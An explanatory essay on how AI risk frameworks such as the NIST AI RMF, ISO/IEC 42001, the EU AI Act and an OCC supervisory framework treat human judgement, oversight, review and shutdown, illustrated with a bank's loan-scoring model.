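# Human judgement and oversight in AI risk management frameworks

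## Risk management frameworks and the three uses of human judgement

An AI risk management framework is a set of steps an organisation follows to identify, measure, control and monitor the harms an AI system may cause. Some frameworks are advice, some are standards that an auditor can check, and some are law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares three that organisations working across borders commonly have to deal with, and finds human oversight and accountability in all of them. But the frameworks agree less than this suggests, because "human judgement" and related terms cover several jobs that different people do at different times, and a framework can be precise about one job and vague about another.

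*Framing Risk* (2023) is the opening chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards and guidance. It defines risk more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A model that misspells a customer's name every week may pose less risk than one that, once in several years, causes a family to lose its house. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to the organisation, so a company that counts only its own losses leaves out part of the risk.

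For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The model bases its estimate on facts from the application, such as income, existing debts and repayment history. It recommends lending if the estimate is below a cut-off set by the bank, and refusal if it is above. A loan officer reads the recommendation alongside the applicant's file and makes the decision. The bank may wrongly refuse someone who would have repaid, leaving that person without the car or shop lease they needed the loan for. Or it may lend to someone who defaults, in which case the bank loses money and the borrower has a debt they cannot afford. Each error has its own likelihood and severity, and both may affect some groups of applicants more often than others.

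No model predicts repayment perfectly, so the bank must decide how much of each kind of error to accept. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation or society is prepared to accept, and residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. NIST leaves the choice of tolerance to the organisation, within the limits set by law and sector rules, and warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because it wastes scarce resources.

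### Guidance, standards and law

NIST released version 1.0 of its voluntary framework in January 2023. The framework's *Executive Summary* (2023) offers it to organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. Nobody certifies banks against it or fines them for ignoring it, though Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement offices increasingly expect suppliers to follow it. A revision is under way, and in July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 version remains current until the revised one is published.

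Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An accredited outside body can audit an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years with yearly checks. The auditor certifies the management system, meaning the organisation's policies, roles, records and procedures for handling AI. A customer learns little from the certificate about whether a particular model, such as a bank's loan model, is any good.

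The European Union's AI Act is binding law, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and it lists credit scoring by name among its high-risk uses. (The duties for such systems begin in December 2027.)

A bank can therefore hold the ISO certificate and still break the law. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". The law and the NIST framework can also lead to different ratings of the same model's risk. European law classes the loan model as high-risk because lending decisions are on its list of high-risk uses, but the bank might find the residual risk modest if it measures the model in context, as NIST advises. Dhiman advises recording both ratings rather than averaging them. That seems right, since the legal category determines what the bank must do, whatever its own tests show.

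In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but a bank can use it to anticipate what an examiner is likely to ask. The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. On this view, a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative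 models and AI agents (an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with little human input between them). A conventional scoring model like the one at the lending desk falls chiefly under the OCC's separate principles for managing model risk.

### NIST's seven characteristics and four functions

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from NIST. A trustworthiness characteristic is a property that a trustworthy AI system should have, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) contains seven entries, several of them pairs:

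- Valid and reliable: the system does the job its makers intended, and keeps doing it over time under the conditions of real use.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attack, and it copes with unexpected events or at least fails gently.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and can trace who made which decisions about it.
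- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system arrived at an output and what that output means for their purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation has looked for bias in the data, in its own institutions and in human thinking, and has dealt with what it found.

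Validity and reliability are the base for the other properties of trustworthy AI, because privacy and security cannot make a system trustworthy if it does not work. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other properties. An early NIST draft divided the properties into technical and socio-technical ones. By 2023, NIST called them all socio-technical, meaning that they depend both on the software and on how people and organisations build, use and are affected by the system.

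The characteristics describe what to aim at. For the work of getting there, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies, assigns roles and builds a culture that takes risk seriously.
- Map: it establishes what the system is for, where people will use it, whom it may affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it tests the system and tracks its risks, with numbers where it can and by other means where it cannot.
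- Manage: it ranks the risks and responds, by reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting each one.

At the bank, governing means naming the executive who owns the loan model. Mapping means writing down who applies for these loans and what a refusal costs them. The bank should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to use a model at all. Measuring means checking how often the model is wrong, and for whom, before launch and regularly afterwards. Managing means moving the cut-off, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and most organisations would map next, but NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist. The order is loose, and the work repeats for as long as the system is in use.

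### Three uses of human judgement

Human judgement is a person's reasoned choice where no measurement settles the matter. In risk management, people use it when they choose what to measure and how much error to accept, when they oversee a system while it runs, and when they answer for what it did.

Before a bank uses a model to assess loan applicants, it chooses how it will evaluate the model. NIST says that people should use judgement in choosing the metrics for each trustworthiness characteristic and the exact thresholds for those metrics. A metric is a quantity by which the bank judges its model, such as the share of approved borrowers who default, or the gap in refusal rates between two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. A threshold is the value of that quantity at which the bank must act, escalate the matter or refuse to deploy the model. The bank can calculate its default rate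 from data, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable.

Trade-offs between characteristics call for the same sort of judgement. A simple model that an officer can explain to a refused applicant may predict repayment slightly worse than a complicated one. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST observes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off and its size, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should resolve it openly and be able to justify the result. NIST also wants organisations to document risks that no available metric captures, so that there is a record of what was not measured. At the bank, a risk committee that includes data scientists and lawyers is responsible for all of this, and a single decision by the committee affects every applicant.

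Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. It includes human review, the examination of a particular output. A bank's loan officer, for example, reviews each file using information the model may not have received, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment or signs that a payslip was forged. Oversight also includes work that no single file would prompt. Someone has to notice when refusals in one district double, and have the power to switch the model off while the bank finds out why.

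Accountability means having to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. Suppose the bank refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it, and she complains. The officer signed the refusal, a committee chose the cut-off, an executive approved the model, and an outside company may have built it. NIST places responsibility for decisions about AI risk, such as the choice to use this model, with an organisation's executive leadership. But somebody must still judge whether this refusal was defensible and what the bank owes her.

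These jobs are easy to confuse because one person at a small lender might do all of them, and each involves a human. But a bank that only puts an officer at the end of the process has done one of the three. The officer did not choose the cut-off, and reading files one at a time is a poor way to discover that it is wrong. The officer's signature also does not settle who compensates a wronged applicant. Individual files still need review, because even a well-chosen cut-off does not help detect a forged payslip.

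### In the loop and on the loop

Most oversight terms describe a person's place in the decision process. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The lending desk as described has a human in the loop, since applicants get neither a loan nor a refusal until the officer decides. If the bank instead let the model grant small loans by itself, with the officer watching and able to halt them, the officer would be on the loop.

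Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework adds that, in the second arrangement, the person watching needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. An officer who receives a list of approvals the morning after the money has gone out has only the authority. The OCC suggests that banks set the level of human involvement by the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of decisions and how easily someone can reverse them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly recommends in a May 2026 checklist formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter arrangements where it is low.

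Each position has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approving every case gives the tightest control but is the slowest option, and that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Watching from outside keeps the process fast but depends on sustained attention. The same work describes a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance but sees harm to any one individual late. At the bank, that would be the committee reading quarterly default figures. Its work overlaps heavily with choosing metrics and thresholds, which is one more reason people confuse the jobs.

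Writers also disagree on what "in the loop" means. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several sources: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback or labels that a model learns from. A clerk who labels old loan files as "repaid" or "defaulted" is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but has no say in whether any applicant gets a loan.

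*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sets aside the metaphor of loops and classifies human roles by what the person's action causes. An officer whose approval is required for a decision to exist is constitutive, a working part of the process that produces it. A supervisor who stands outside that process and can block or change its result is corrective, and only this role counts as oversight under their definition. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this scheme and concludes that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. That is hard to dispute, but the stricter definition also awkwardly excludes an officer who reads each file carefully and regularly overrules the model, even though most people would say that officer is overseeing it. The OCC takes the broader view and lists both loop arrangements under control and under oversight.

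There are four positions on human oversight in AI risk management. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much human review its systems need. The European Union legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Other frameworks start from the organisation's accountability and treat human review as one control among many. Critics doubt that people in or on the loop can do what lawmakers and managers expect of them.

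## NIST's two answers on technical and socio-technical characteristics

NIST has given two different answers on whether some properties of an AI system are purely technical. In March 2022 it sorted the properties into classes and called for human judgement on metrics and thresholds in only one of them. By January 2023 it had dropped the classes, called every trustworthiness characteristic socio-technical, and recommended human judgement for all of them. A bank that followed the first answer could treat its loan model's accuracy as a matter for engineers. Under the second, someone also has to decide how accurate the model needs to be, which the engineers' tests cannot determine.

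### The three classes of March 2022

The scheme first appeared in NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion paper that sorted risks largely by how an organisation could detect them. Software could measure some automatically, while others depended on how people understood a system or its output. A third group, which included fairness and accountability, depended so heavily on context that nobody could measure them consistently across fields.

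The classes passed, with small changes, into the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which came out on 17 March 2022:

- Technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience. Designers and developers control these directly and can measure them with standard tests.
- Socio-technical characteristics: explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias. These concern how people use and perceive a system, alone, in groups and in society at large.
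- Guiding principles: fairness, accountability and transparency. These express a society's norms and values, which an organisation can turn into specific requirements, some of them numerical.

NIST separated the first two classes because they are measured differently. It wrote that socio-technical characteristics need significant human input and "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". For example, a program can count how often a loan model predicted default for borrowers who repaid, and repeat the count after every update. But someone has to ask loan officers to find out whether they understand what the model's score means.

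This arrangement is useful because separating what the developer controls from what depends on the users shows both sides what to work on, and makes it harder for either to blame the other. A company that sells one loan model to forty banks can test the model's resistance to attack once for all of them, but it cannot test how the officers at each bank will read the scores. NIST had argued in 2021 that engineers could in principle develop technical measures that work in any field, write the required values into a system's specification, and then manage these risks much as they manage those of other engineered systems.

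The classes also discourage overclaiming, such as a vendor advertising a model as fair because it scored well on a statistical fairness test. In the March draft, NIST made fairness a guiding principle and warned that deciding what is fair is not generally just a technical exercise. Safety is on the socio-technical list for a similar reason, although engineers routinely test for it. The 2021 paper compares safety to the approval of medical devices, where the US regulator convenes expert panels to set the standard for a new kind of device. That standard changes with the state of the art and with what society expects.

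Some outsiders found the scheme useful. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, thought a common taxonomy would make AI risks easier to discuss. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, used the existing classes and asked NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" to the socio-technical list.

### Judgement inside the technical class

The difficulty starts with accuracy, the first of the technical characteristics. In the same draft, NIST wrote that finding an accuracy threshold to match acceptable risk is "highly context-dependent". An error rate that is acceptable when a bank chooses whom to send a leaflet about loans might be unacceptable when it decides who gets a loan. NIST also explained that thresholds can involve human values as well as technical factors. Its example of a technical factor was an error rate for detecting bias, although it listed managing bias as a socio-technical characteristic.

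The line between technical and socio-technical characteristics is unclear in other entries too. NIST put interpretability among the characteristics that no automated process could measure, but noted that psychometric instruments, such as questionnaires, can readily measure how much people's interpretations vary. For reliability, a technical characteristic, the 2021 paper suggested Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that shows how closely several raters agree, and the raters are often people. The March draft includes transparency both in its description of the socio-technical class and as a guiding principle.

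Much of NIST's scheme still holds if we separate measuring a property from deciding what value is acceptable. The two classes differ in measurement, since software can do most of the measuring for accuracy but little of it for explainability. But the bank has to decide what is acceptable in both cases, so NIST had no good reason in March 2022 to require human judgement about thresholds for explainability without mentioning it for accuracy.

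### One sentence about human judgement

The requirement for judgement is a single sentence, which NIST moved and edited over fifteen months:

| Text | Verb | Which metrics and thresholds the sentence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, October 2021 | "must" | Those for technical measures |
| Initial draft, March 2022 | "must" | Those for socio-technical characteristics |
| Second draft, August 2022 | "must" | Those for all seven characteristics |
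| Version 1.0, January 2023 | "should" | Those for all seven characteristics |

In the oldest version, from 2021, NIST asked how anyone could know which technical measures suit a given task, and answered that "human judgment must be employed" in choosing the metrics and their values. This answer appeared under the socio-technical heading because people make the choice, even though the measures they choose are technical. In the March draft, NIST cut the question and placed the answer directly after a statement that socio-technical characteristics, unlike technical ones, need significant human input, which made the answer seem unrelated to accuracy.

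Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes technical characteristics as generally measurable by statistical methods and socio-technical ones as requiring human judgement to measure. This goes further than NIST did. The summary omits NIST's word "yet" and treats judgement as the way to measure socio-technical characteristics, whereas NIST meant judgement about what to measure and where to set the limit.

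The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, does not divide the characteristics into classes, and its sentence on human judgement covers all of them. This was partly a return to the 2021 position, because the sentence again covered technical measures.

In January 2023 NIST changed "must" to "should". The change had no legal effect because the framework was voluntary throughout. It may have been part of a general softening, since NIST also changed "always" to "usually" in a nearby statement that trade-offs are involved. Still, the two verbs mean different things. "Must" is accurate as a description, because someone has to choose every threshold. If a bank accepts the default cut-off in a supplier's software, the supplier's staff have made that judgement. "Should" is advice, most sensibly read as meaning that the bank ought to make the choice itself, knowingly.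 A careless reader could instead conclude that judgement is optional and that some thresholds can be set without it.

### Why the classes went

NIST does not appear to have published a reason for dropping the classes. In its note to reviewers, NIST wrote only that the second draft reflected "the constructive feedback received". Another law firm's account, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), ranks the removal among the most significant changes in the draft but also gives no explanation from NIST.

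The public comments on the first draft give some clues. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that does research for the US government, asked NIST to clarify its categories and the distinction between risks and characteristics. Mehdi Dadfarnia raised several issues with the taxonomy, starting with how it linked the characteristics to the guiding principles. The consultancy Avanade, in notes on its copy of the draft, objected that privacy is an outcome rather than a characteristic of a system, because people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private itself.

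The clearest criticism came after the event. In September 2022 five researchers praised NIST for removing a "confusing split" and for confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement. Their letter, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), is good evidence of how informed readers understood the change, though it cannot have caused it. (NIST does seem to have read such letters closely. The researchers asked for "trustworthiness characteristics" in place of "trustworthy characteristics", and for a mention of abuse and misuse under security. Version 1.0 has both.)

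NIST most likely dropped the categories because commenters found them unclear and its own remarks on thresholds had already undermined them. Its thinking had also changed. Near the start of the second draft, it described AI systems as "socio-technical in nature", the product of human, organisational and technical factors, which makes a purely technical class hard to justify. Even then, it wrote only that "many" of the characteristics were directly connected to social dynamics and human behaviour, and it did not write "all" until January.

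### The seven characteristics in version 1.0

NIST combined the twelve items of March 2022 into seven entries. Accuracy and robustness became parts of validity. Fairness and managing bias, which had been in different classes, became one entry. The list is still in use. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute, reports that NIST is preparing guidance for sectors such as energy and water. In its concept note, NIST plans to use the characteristics as the framework defines them.

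The entries vary a good deal in how much they have about people.

| Characteristic | What NIST writes about people | What NIST leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy measures should take account of how people and the system work together. A person may have to intervene where the system cannot detect or correct its own errors. | Who intervenes, and who decides how accurate is accurate enough |
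| Safe | Deployers need clear information, and they and end users have to make responsible decisions. Useful precautions include the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a misbehaving system. | Who has the authority to stop the system, and who judges it safe enough to start |
| Secure and resilient | People appear only by implication, as those who might attack, abuse or misuse the system. | Any role for human judgement or oversight, including who responds to an attack |
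| Accountable and transparent | People should get information that suits their role and knowledge. Organisations should consider how an operator or user will learn of a harmful outcome. | Which person or organisation answers for a particular outcome |
| Explainable and interpretable | Descriptions of the system should fit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. They help people who operate or oversee it to understand its outputs. | Whether someone who understands an output has the power to reject it |
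| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy safeguards autonomy, identity and dignity, including people's ability to consent to disclosure. | Who decides how much accuracy to give up for privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and between uses. People bring their own biases to the design, operation and maintenance of a system. | Whose idea of fairness prevails when people disagree |

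Most of the gaps concern who decides. NIST deals with roles elsewhere in the framework, and the sentence about human judgement in the chapter's introduction covers all seven entries. But a security engineer who turns straight to the entry on security will find no sign that anyone has to make a judgement. Someone at the bank must still decide, for instance, whether to keep the loan model running during a suspected attack or have the officers handle every file by hand.

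The individual entries also changed in ways that the general sentence doesn't show. The March 2022 draft stated that accuracy thresholds depend on context, but version 1.0 does not. Version 1.0 also omits the assessors, mentioned in both drafts, who can identify privacy problems in the way a system processes data. NIST did add human intervention to the entries on validity and safety. Together, these changes shift the role of people in these entries from setting and applying standards towards stepping in when something goes wrong. A reader could conclude that this is mostly what human judgement is for, although the introduction calls for it much earlier, when the organisation chooses its metrics.

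### What "socio-technical" means when it covers everything

NIST writes that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes". This claim is easiest to doubt for accuracy, because accuracy looks like simple arithmetic. The loan model's accuracy is therefore a fair test of the claim.

To calculate the model's accuracy, the bank compares predictions with what borrowers did. It has this information only for people it lent to, so years of decisions by loan officers have shaped the data. Somebody also chose what counts as a default, perhaps three missed payments, and a different definition would give a different error rate. If the bank opens branches in a new region where applicants differ from those in the training data, the model may become less accurate even though its code hasn't changed. The accuracy figure therefore describes the model as this bank uses it, with these applicants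 and this definition of default. For this reason, NIST wants accuracy tests to use data representative of the expected conditions of use, and the test method to be documented.

NIST's claim about what the error count depends on does not make automated testing less useful. Software still counts the errors faster and more consistently than a person would.

However, because version 1.0 calls every characteristic socio-technical, the term cannot help anyone divide up the work. The March 2022 draft gave developers a short list of things to test and improve directly, which version 1.0 lacks. NIST partly replaces the list by noting that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently, and by suggesting that subject experts help interpret test results and fit the tests to the conditions of use. An experienced lender might point out, for example, that the test data come from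 a boom, when few people defaulted. Organisations must still work out for themselves who is responsible for which parts of each characteristic. That is extra work, but the draft's approach was worse because it encouraged organisations to leave the acceptable error rate to engineers who might know nothing about how a wrongful refusal affects an applicant.

The consultancy Avanade made a more basic objection to NIST's second draft. It argued that "accountable" cannot describe an AI system, since that would mean praising, blaming or penalising it, and that bias and privacy are human constructs which a system can affect. This is right if "system" means only the software, but the objection is much weaker if the word also covers the bank that runs it, because a bank can be accountable. NIST's claim about socio-technical attributes depends on the wider meaning, yet the second draft defines an AI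 system as "an engineered or machine-based system", which sounds like the software alone. Version 1.0 has a trace of the same problem. It calls all the characteristics socio-technical, then immediately adds that accountability and transparency also relate to a system's internal processes and its external setting. In March 2022, NIST had classed those two as guiding principles, separate from the technical and socio-technical characteristics.

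### Bias as the worked case

NIST applied the socio-technical view to one characteristic before extending it to the rest. In March 2022, the same month as the first draft, it published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270). The publication aimed to be a first step towards "detailed socio-technical guidance for identifying and managing AI bias" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022).

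The framework refers readers to that publication for its three categories of bias, all of which can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. NIST describes systemic bias as present in data, an organisation's norms and practices, and society at large. At the bank, it might come from decades of having no branches in poorer districts, so few people there built up a borrowing record. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the population. If only 200 of 50,000 past loans went to self-employed people, the model's estimates for them will be poor. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people interpret a system's output, fill in missing information or think about the system's purpose. A loan officer who has just seen a high risk score may read an ordinary gap in employment as a bad sign.

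Standard tests are best at finding statistical bias. The bank can detect it by comparing the model's error rates for employed and self-employed borrowers. Tests of the model alone cannot show what the officer does with the score or who never applies. NIST warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or without good internet access. Training may not correct the officer's bias either. In the August draft, NIST observed that human biases are implicit, so greater awareness of them "does not assure control or improvement". The entry on fairness in version 1.0 omits that warning.

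Someone must still judge whether a measured difference is harmful. Avanade's notes on NIST's first draft describe a loan algorithm that rejects people in one postal area more often than people elsewhere with virtually the same finances. The consultancy saw this as a known flaw that needed fixing and doubted that it was a "risk", at least for the lender. But NIST counts harm to individuals and communities as well as to the organisation, and people in that postal area face a risk, in the ordinary sense, of being refused a loan. The lender and the applicants could see the same statistical result and still disagree about whether it shows a problem and who has to pay to fix it.

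### What measuring a trade-off leaves undecided

The same limit applies when two characteristics conflict, as fairness and privacy can. NIST pointed out in 2021 that checking a system for fairness often requires data that some people consider private. For example, a bank cannot compare refusal rates between ethnic groups unless it records or infers its applicants' ethnicity.

NIST observes that analysis can show the size of a trade-off but cannot resolve it. Suppose the bank estimates that a complicated model would wrongly refuse 200 applicants a year and a simple one 260, and that only the simple one lets an officer tell a refused applicant the reason. More testing could make those estimates more precise, but it could not establish whether giving every refused applicant the reason is worth 60 more wrongful refusals. Applicants might disagree, and those whom only the simple model would refuse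 have an obvious interest in the answer.

NIST gives the bank some help with such a choice, but two of its statements seem to conflict. It expects some characteristics to matter more than others in a given setting, which suggests that a bank may accept less of one to get more of another. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, this means that any tradeoff that further lowers the weakest characteristic makes the whole system less trustworthy. The two statements are compatible if the bank first sets a minimum for each characteristic and makes tradeoffs only above those minimums. NIST does not say this explicitly, and it sets no minimums.

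NIST wants openness about the choice and input from a broad set of interested parties on whether to use the system at all. For the bank, that would mean recording why it preferred one model and the estimated number of wrongful refusals, and hearing from borrowers as well as its own data scientists. The chapter on trustworthiness does not specify who at the bank should sign that record or what should happen if the borrowers object.

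## What NIST asks of organisations on human review

NIST says each organisation should decide how much human oversight each of its AI systems needs, and write the decision down. For example, a bank might require an officer to approve every loan refusal, but not require anyone to check what its spam filter blocks. NIST also asks for a record of who does what, evidence that the oversight works, and a plan for switching the system off.

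The relevant provisions are in the Core, the part of the framework that contains the four functions. NIST words each provision as an outcome that the organisation should bring about, and leaves the method open. It suggests methods in an online companion, the Playbook, which NIST describes as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. Seven provisions bear most directly on human review:

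| Provision | What the organisation should have | A concrete suggestion from the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies that define and separate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them | Set policies for each arrangement of people and AI in line with the organisation's risk tolerance, and document them |
| Map 2.2 | A record of the system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output | Test people and system together in close to real conditions |
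| Map 3.4 | A process for defining and assessing operators' proficiency | Develop a certification procedure for operating the system in a defined context |
| Map 3.5 | Oversight processes that it has defined, assessed and documented | Evaluate the oversight itself for validity and reliability, and retest after extensive changes |
| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the most significant risks first, and a record of what it will not or cannot measure | Give a reason for each decision not to measure |
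| Measure 1.3 | Regular assessments by independent assessors, or by inside experts who were not front-line developers of the system | Check that testers and overseers have enough independence, standing and resources |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for bypassing or switching off a system that departs from its intended use | Regularly review the incident thresholds that trigger a bypass or shutdown |

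### Roles and proficiency

Under Govern 3.2, the bank writes down who uses the loan model, who monitors its overall performance and who can suspend it. The *Map* chapter of NIST's Playbook advises organisations to distinguish the people who oversee a system from those who use it. An officer whose job description covers only loan files will reasonably assume that someone else is monitoring the model.

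Govern 3.2 applies to "human-AI configurations", a term that NIST uses in two senses. In its guidance on Govern 3.2, NIST limits the term to arrangements in which an AI system is explicitly a member of a mostly human team. In its guidance on Map 3.4, configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual, and include a system that a person consults for a second opinion. The wider sense is more useful. Few banks would call a scoring model a team member, so a bank using the narrow sense could conclude that half of Govern 3.2 does not apply to its lending desk.

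Map 3.4 concerns whether the people who operate a system are skilled enough to do so. A bank that followed the Playbook might require an officer to pass an exercise that included some applications outside the loan model's limits before she could use the model. NIST does not expect her to become a data scientist. It gives the example of physicians, who contribute medical knowledge, and sees the challenge as using that knowledge without replacing it.

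NIST was less confident in August 2022, when it warned in the framework's second draft that experts in a field may be unable to oversee AI systems they did not build. It left that warning out of version 1.0. In the Playbook it writes only that such experts rarely help to design the systems they use, may not know machine learning and probably won't need to. It is reasonable not to require that knowledge for reviewing individual files, since an experienced officer can spot a forged payslip without knowing how the model works. But she probably can't tell from those files that the model gives too much weight to an applicant's postcode. The warning was worth keeping, because a bank that reads only the later text could make her responsible for finding faults in the model as well as checking files.

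### Testing the reviewers as well as the model

Map 2.2 covers a system's knowledge limits, the points beyond which it has no good basis for an output. For example, the loan model's training data may include very few people who had recently moved from abroad, and the officer needs to know that when one applies. To test officers and model together, the bank could give its officers several hundred old files with the model's recommendations, at the pace of a normal working day, and compare their decisions with what the borrowers later did. Testing the model alone would not reveal officers who follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. NIST mentions both over-trust and under-trust as influences on the final decision.

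Map 3.5 goes further and covers the quality of the oversight. In high-stakes settings, NIST considers it "of vital importance" to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deploying the system. The Playbook uses the terms validity and reliability, which researchers normally apply to tests and measurements. Oversight would be valid if it caught the errors it exists to catch, and reliable if it did so consistently. A bank could slip 50 files with known bad recommendations into the ordinary workload and count how many the officers correct. It could then repeat the exercise with other officers to see whether the results agree. NIST gives no guidance on whether correcting 15 of the 50, for example, would be enough.

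NIST knows that the results may be discouraging. Its reading lists for Govern 3.2, Map 2.2 and Map 3.5 all include Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a well-known critique of relying on human reviewers.

The bank might also decide not to run such a test. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation may leave out risks that it "will not" measure, as well as those it cannot, provided it documents them. NIST's Playbook chapter *Measure* suggests giving a reason for each omission and listing the metrics that the organisation considered but did not use. The list is useful because a later reader can see, for example, that the bank considered estimating wrongful refusals but decided against it because of the cost. But the bank could also satisfy Measure 1.1 by recording that it does not measure how often officers correct the model, although this omission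 fits badly with Map 3.5.

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve someone other than the system's front-line developers. Because NIST's wording is "and/or independent assessors", a bank can rely entirely on its own staff. The Playbook partly makes up for this by suggesting that assessors have both independence and standing. Standing matters because executives are unlikely to postpone a launch on the word of a junior analyst, even one who had no part in building the loan model. NIST also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority to change them.

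### Switching the system off

In its guidance on Manage 2.4, NIST lists the circumstances in which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system:

- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- The organisation lacks the capacity to fix it adequately.
- The available fixes would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring has revealed an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

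NIST treats the thresholds for these decisions as part of routine monitoring. Choosing them early helps. If the bank has already decided to suspend the model when wrongful refusals double in any district, the manager on duty doesn't have to argue for suspension while customers are waiting.

The Playbook also covers backup arrangements, which are easy to neglect. A bank that has cut its lending staff from forty to six because the model does most of the work cannot go back to deciding every application by hand. Its manager has the authority to switch the model off but will hesitate because doing so would stop all lending. After a shutdown, NIST wants the organisation to preserve the evidence and look for the root cause.

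Measure 3.3 also asks organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use what they learn in their evaluation metrics. Manage 4.1 includes appeal and override in the plan for monitoring a deployed system. Appeals are valuable to a lender because, without them, it may never learn that it wrongly refused an applicant, whereas defaults show up in its accounts.

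### Appendix C on people working with AI

NIST is more open about how little it knows in an appendix on human-AI interaction. Appendix C of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* contains four issues that call for more thought and research:

- Roles: organisations need to define and separate the roles of people who make decisions with AI systems and people who oversee them.
- Bias: people bring individual and group biases to the design and use of a system, and an opaque system can make the effects worse.
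- Varying results: in some tasks, such as judgements based on perception, a person and an AI system together can be more biased than either alone. In a well-organised team they can complement each other and perform better.
- Presentation: people interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills.

The third issue matters most for human review. If adding a person can make decisions worse, an organisation has to find out how a reviewer affects the results rather than assume that the reviewer does no harm.

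NIST also accepts that some systems may need no human oversight, and gives the example of models that improve video compression. This is sensible because a compression error usually means a slightly blurred picture, and nobody could inspect every frame. NIST does not explain where between video compression and lending the need for oversight begins.

At the end of the appendix, NIST calls for more study of how much power and incentive people have to challenge AI output. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes, for example, has a reason not to challenge it. NIST adds that it may be useful to collect data on how often people overrule deployed systems, and why.

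The reasons for overrides are essential because a count of overrides alone is hard to interpret. Suppose the loan model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 25 are wrong, and the officers overrule 20, an override rate of 2%. If 18 of those 20 were wrong, the officers have corrected 18 errors and introduced two, which reduces the total from 25 to nine. If only two were wrong, they have corrected two errors and introduced 18, which raises the total to 41.

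### Human involvement as a source of risk

NIST released its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular sector, technology or use, and this one covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists human-AI configuration as one of twelve risks, alongside false output and loss of privacy. The Core treats configuration as something for the organisation to arrange, and the Profile adds that a bad arrangement can itself cause harm.

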